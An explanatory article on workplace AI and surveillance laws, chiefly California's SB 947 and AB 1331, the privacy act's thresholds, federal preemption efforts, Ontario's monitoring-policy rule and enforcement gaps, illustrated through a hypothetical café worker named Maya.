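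California's ban on emotion recognition is wider than the EU's in one respect. The EU ban covers only biometric data, while California's definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications. A California business owner who asks a language model whether an employee's written messages sound resentful would therefore very probably break the law, though the same request wouldn't break the EU ban. Counting how often the employee writes "thank you" remains legal. The California law doesn't stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but it is unclear whether that permits emotion recognition for safety reasons.

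An earlier version would also have restricted face recognition, but legislators dropped that provision. They also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. But the final text lists "an employee" among those who may recover the penalty of up to $500, so lawyers will probably also dispute whether workers can sue.

As enacted, AB 1331 is narrower still and covers only workplace bathrooms. Employers may not monitor staff there, and employees may generally leave tracking devices outside. An earlier version, summarized in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), also protected break rooms, locker rooms and time off duty. Employers may still check a device when someone enters and leaves, so the software could record that Maya spent nine minutes in the bathroom, and those minutes could count against her on an idle timer.

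California already banned audio and video recording in toilets and changing rooms, so AB 1331 mainly extends the ban to trackers, headsets and similar devices. It carries the same penalty of up to $500.

### Why most small firms escape the privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives employees rights to see, correct and delete their data, the closest American equivalent to the GDPR. But it applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests:

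- annual revenue above $26.625 million, a figure the state adjusts for inflation
- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households a year
- earning at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data

None of these tests depends on the number of employees. A café with $900,000 in annual revenue would have to grow about thirtyfold to meet the revenue test, while an online shop with nine employees could meet the second test through its advertising trackers.

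From January 2027, businesses that do fall under the act face additional rules if software replaces or largely replaces human judgement in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. They must tell workers in advance, explain how the software works and usually offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. They must also assess the risks. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* reports that the state's privacy agency can require the results as early as April 2028.

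SB 947 therefore provides most of the legal protection for workers in a small café. It applies only when the owner disciplines or dismisses someone, so it doesn't give Maya a right to know about the software before then. If the owner scores her for a year but never acts on the score, she may never find out about it.

### The argument over the laws

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 947, he agreed that automated decisions could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought employers should be able to use customer ratings to reward good staff.

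McNerney's new bill dropped the notice before use and the limit on customer ratings. Legislators weakened it further before it reached the governor:

| Provision | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| What a worker can ask for | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |
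| Predicting workers' behaviour | Illegal as a basis for employment decisions | Illegal only as a way to punish people for using their rights |

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed even the narrower bill. In a statement on the June version, they complained that it covered low-risk software and businesses of all sizes. They predicted higher prices, heavy paperwork and "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". They also argued that the bill would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce managers' bias. The opponents included associations of restaurants, grocers and family businesses, whose members are often small businesses.

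The cuts partly address this. A café that dismisses one person a year mainly because of a score might spend two hours checking the record and writing the notice. An owner who decides for themselves using ordinary evidence has almost nothing extra to do. But a nervous owner may want a lawyer to check whether the decision relied "primarily" on the software, and an hour of legal advice can cost more than several months of the software.

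The bill lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue and its protection for contractors, according to *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. "It should be a stronger bill," said Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored it. The federation still declared victory when Newsom signed it (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at UC Berkeley, called the new laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said much remained to be done, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

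Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or 12% of all managers, let it decide without human input. The survey is weak evidence for that figure because ResumeBuilder sells CV software, and European researchers found that few firms automate decisions outright. If owners usually make the final decision, the rule against relying "solely" on software will seldom matter, and the law's value will depend on how seriously they take the requirement to corroborate its output.

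For a worker in a small firm, the unions' argument is stronger. Maya's main difficulty is that she doesn't know how the owner reached the decision. If the owner says the software played no part, she gets no notice and has no right to a description of her data. She would have to find out some other way that a score existed before the burden of proof could shift to the owner.

### Could Washington override the states?

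The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law.

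An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress can override one, or a court can strike it down. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules when signing the Californian laws. The day before, Trump had announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

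SB 947 may be harder to challenge than laws on how companies build AI models, because it regulates how employers dismiss people, as states have long done, and doesn't dictate what any model must produce. A broad act of Congress could still override it. Even so, it makes sense for California owners to plan for July 2027, since preparing mostly means keeping notes.

### Ontario and the rest of Canada

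Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees on 1 January to have a written policy on electronic monitoring by 1 March. The policy must state whether the employer monitors staff electronically, and if so how, when and for what purposes. Each part-timer counts as one employee, and the total includes staff at all the employer's locations in the province.

Ontario's rule, in force since 2022, gives employees no new right to privacy. An employer can take a screenshot every minute and score it with AI if its written policy says so. It may also use the data for purposes the policy doesn't mention. Employees can complain to the labour ministry only if the employer fails to give them a copy of the policy in time. The rule is therefore roughly comparable to New York's, except that New York's also covers the smallest firms.

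Canada's federal privacy law covers employees only in federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, so it doesn't protect most café and shop workers in Ontario. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own privacy laws that protect employees in small firms. Quebec's law goes furthest on automated decisions. An employer there who lets software alone decide something about a worker must tell her, explain the main reasons if she asks, and let her put her case to someone who can review the decision.

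### Who enforces the rules, and what a complaint can cost

A firm with nine staff usually has no one of its own to enforce these limits, so a worker has to go to an agency or a court.

| Law | Smallest employer covered | Who enforces it | Can a worker sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the disability act | 15 employees | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Yes, after complaining to the agency |
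| National Labor Relations Act | No minimum staff, but usually $500,000 in sales for shops and restaurants | National Labor Relations Board | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | None | Federal regulators | Yes |
| New York notice law | None | State attorney general | No |
| Illinois biometric law | None | The courts | Yes |
| California SB 947 | None | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors | Not directly |
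| Ontario policy rule | 25 employees | Ministry of Labour | No |

The right to sue makes a large difference to how often a law is enforced. Illinois's biometric law has produced a great many lawsuits because lawyers can earn fees from them. Lawyers can't earn fees from a $500 penalty that only officials can collect, and officials have many other duties. California's state auditor found in 2024 that the Labor Commissioner's office often took two years or longer to resolve ordinary claims for unpaid wages, and a barista who disputes her attendance score but needs next month's rent can't wait that long.

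In a pending New Jersey lawsuit, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who worked from home, alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions dismissed her after she objected to a program called Sentinel AI. She says it photographed her through her webcam every three minutes, or about 160 times a day, and that her doctor cited anxiety and lupus flare-ups, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026).

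Sutherland is part of a large outsourcing group, but small firms can also buy software that uses the webcam. An employee with a medical reason to object may be entitled to an adjustment, such as a different way of showing that she is at her desk. The federal disability act applies only to firms with 15 or more employees, but New Jersey's discrimination law also covers smaller ones.

New Jersey may eventually follow California. In September 2026 the state's union federation began campaigning for a bill on AI at work under the slogan "No one should be fired by a robot", but the bill was still in committee (Gelman, 2026, *Not Fired by a Robot*).

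Most of these laws forbid employers to punish workers who use them. SB 947 protects anyone who asks for a description of their data, complains to the Labor Commissioner or helps with an investigation. Retaliation is hard to prove in a small business, however. In a café with nine staff, the owner will easily guess who complained and can find another reason to cut that worker's shifts. Another California law helps by presuming retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain complaints.

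Maya would be safer complaining with a colleague. If they wrote to the owner together about the attendance software, federal labour law would protect them both, provided the café's sales were high enough. They should keep a dated copy of the letter, because the owner controls nearly all the other records.
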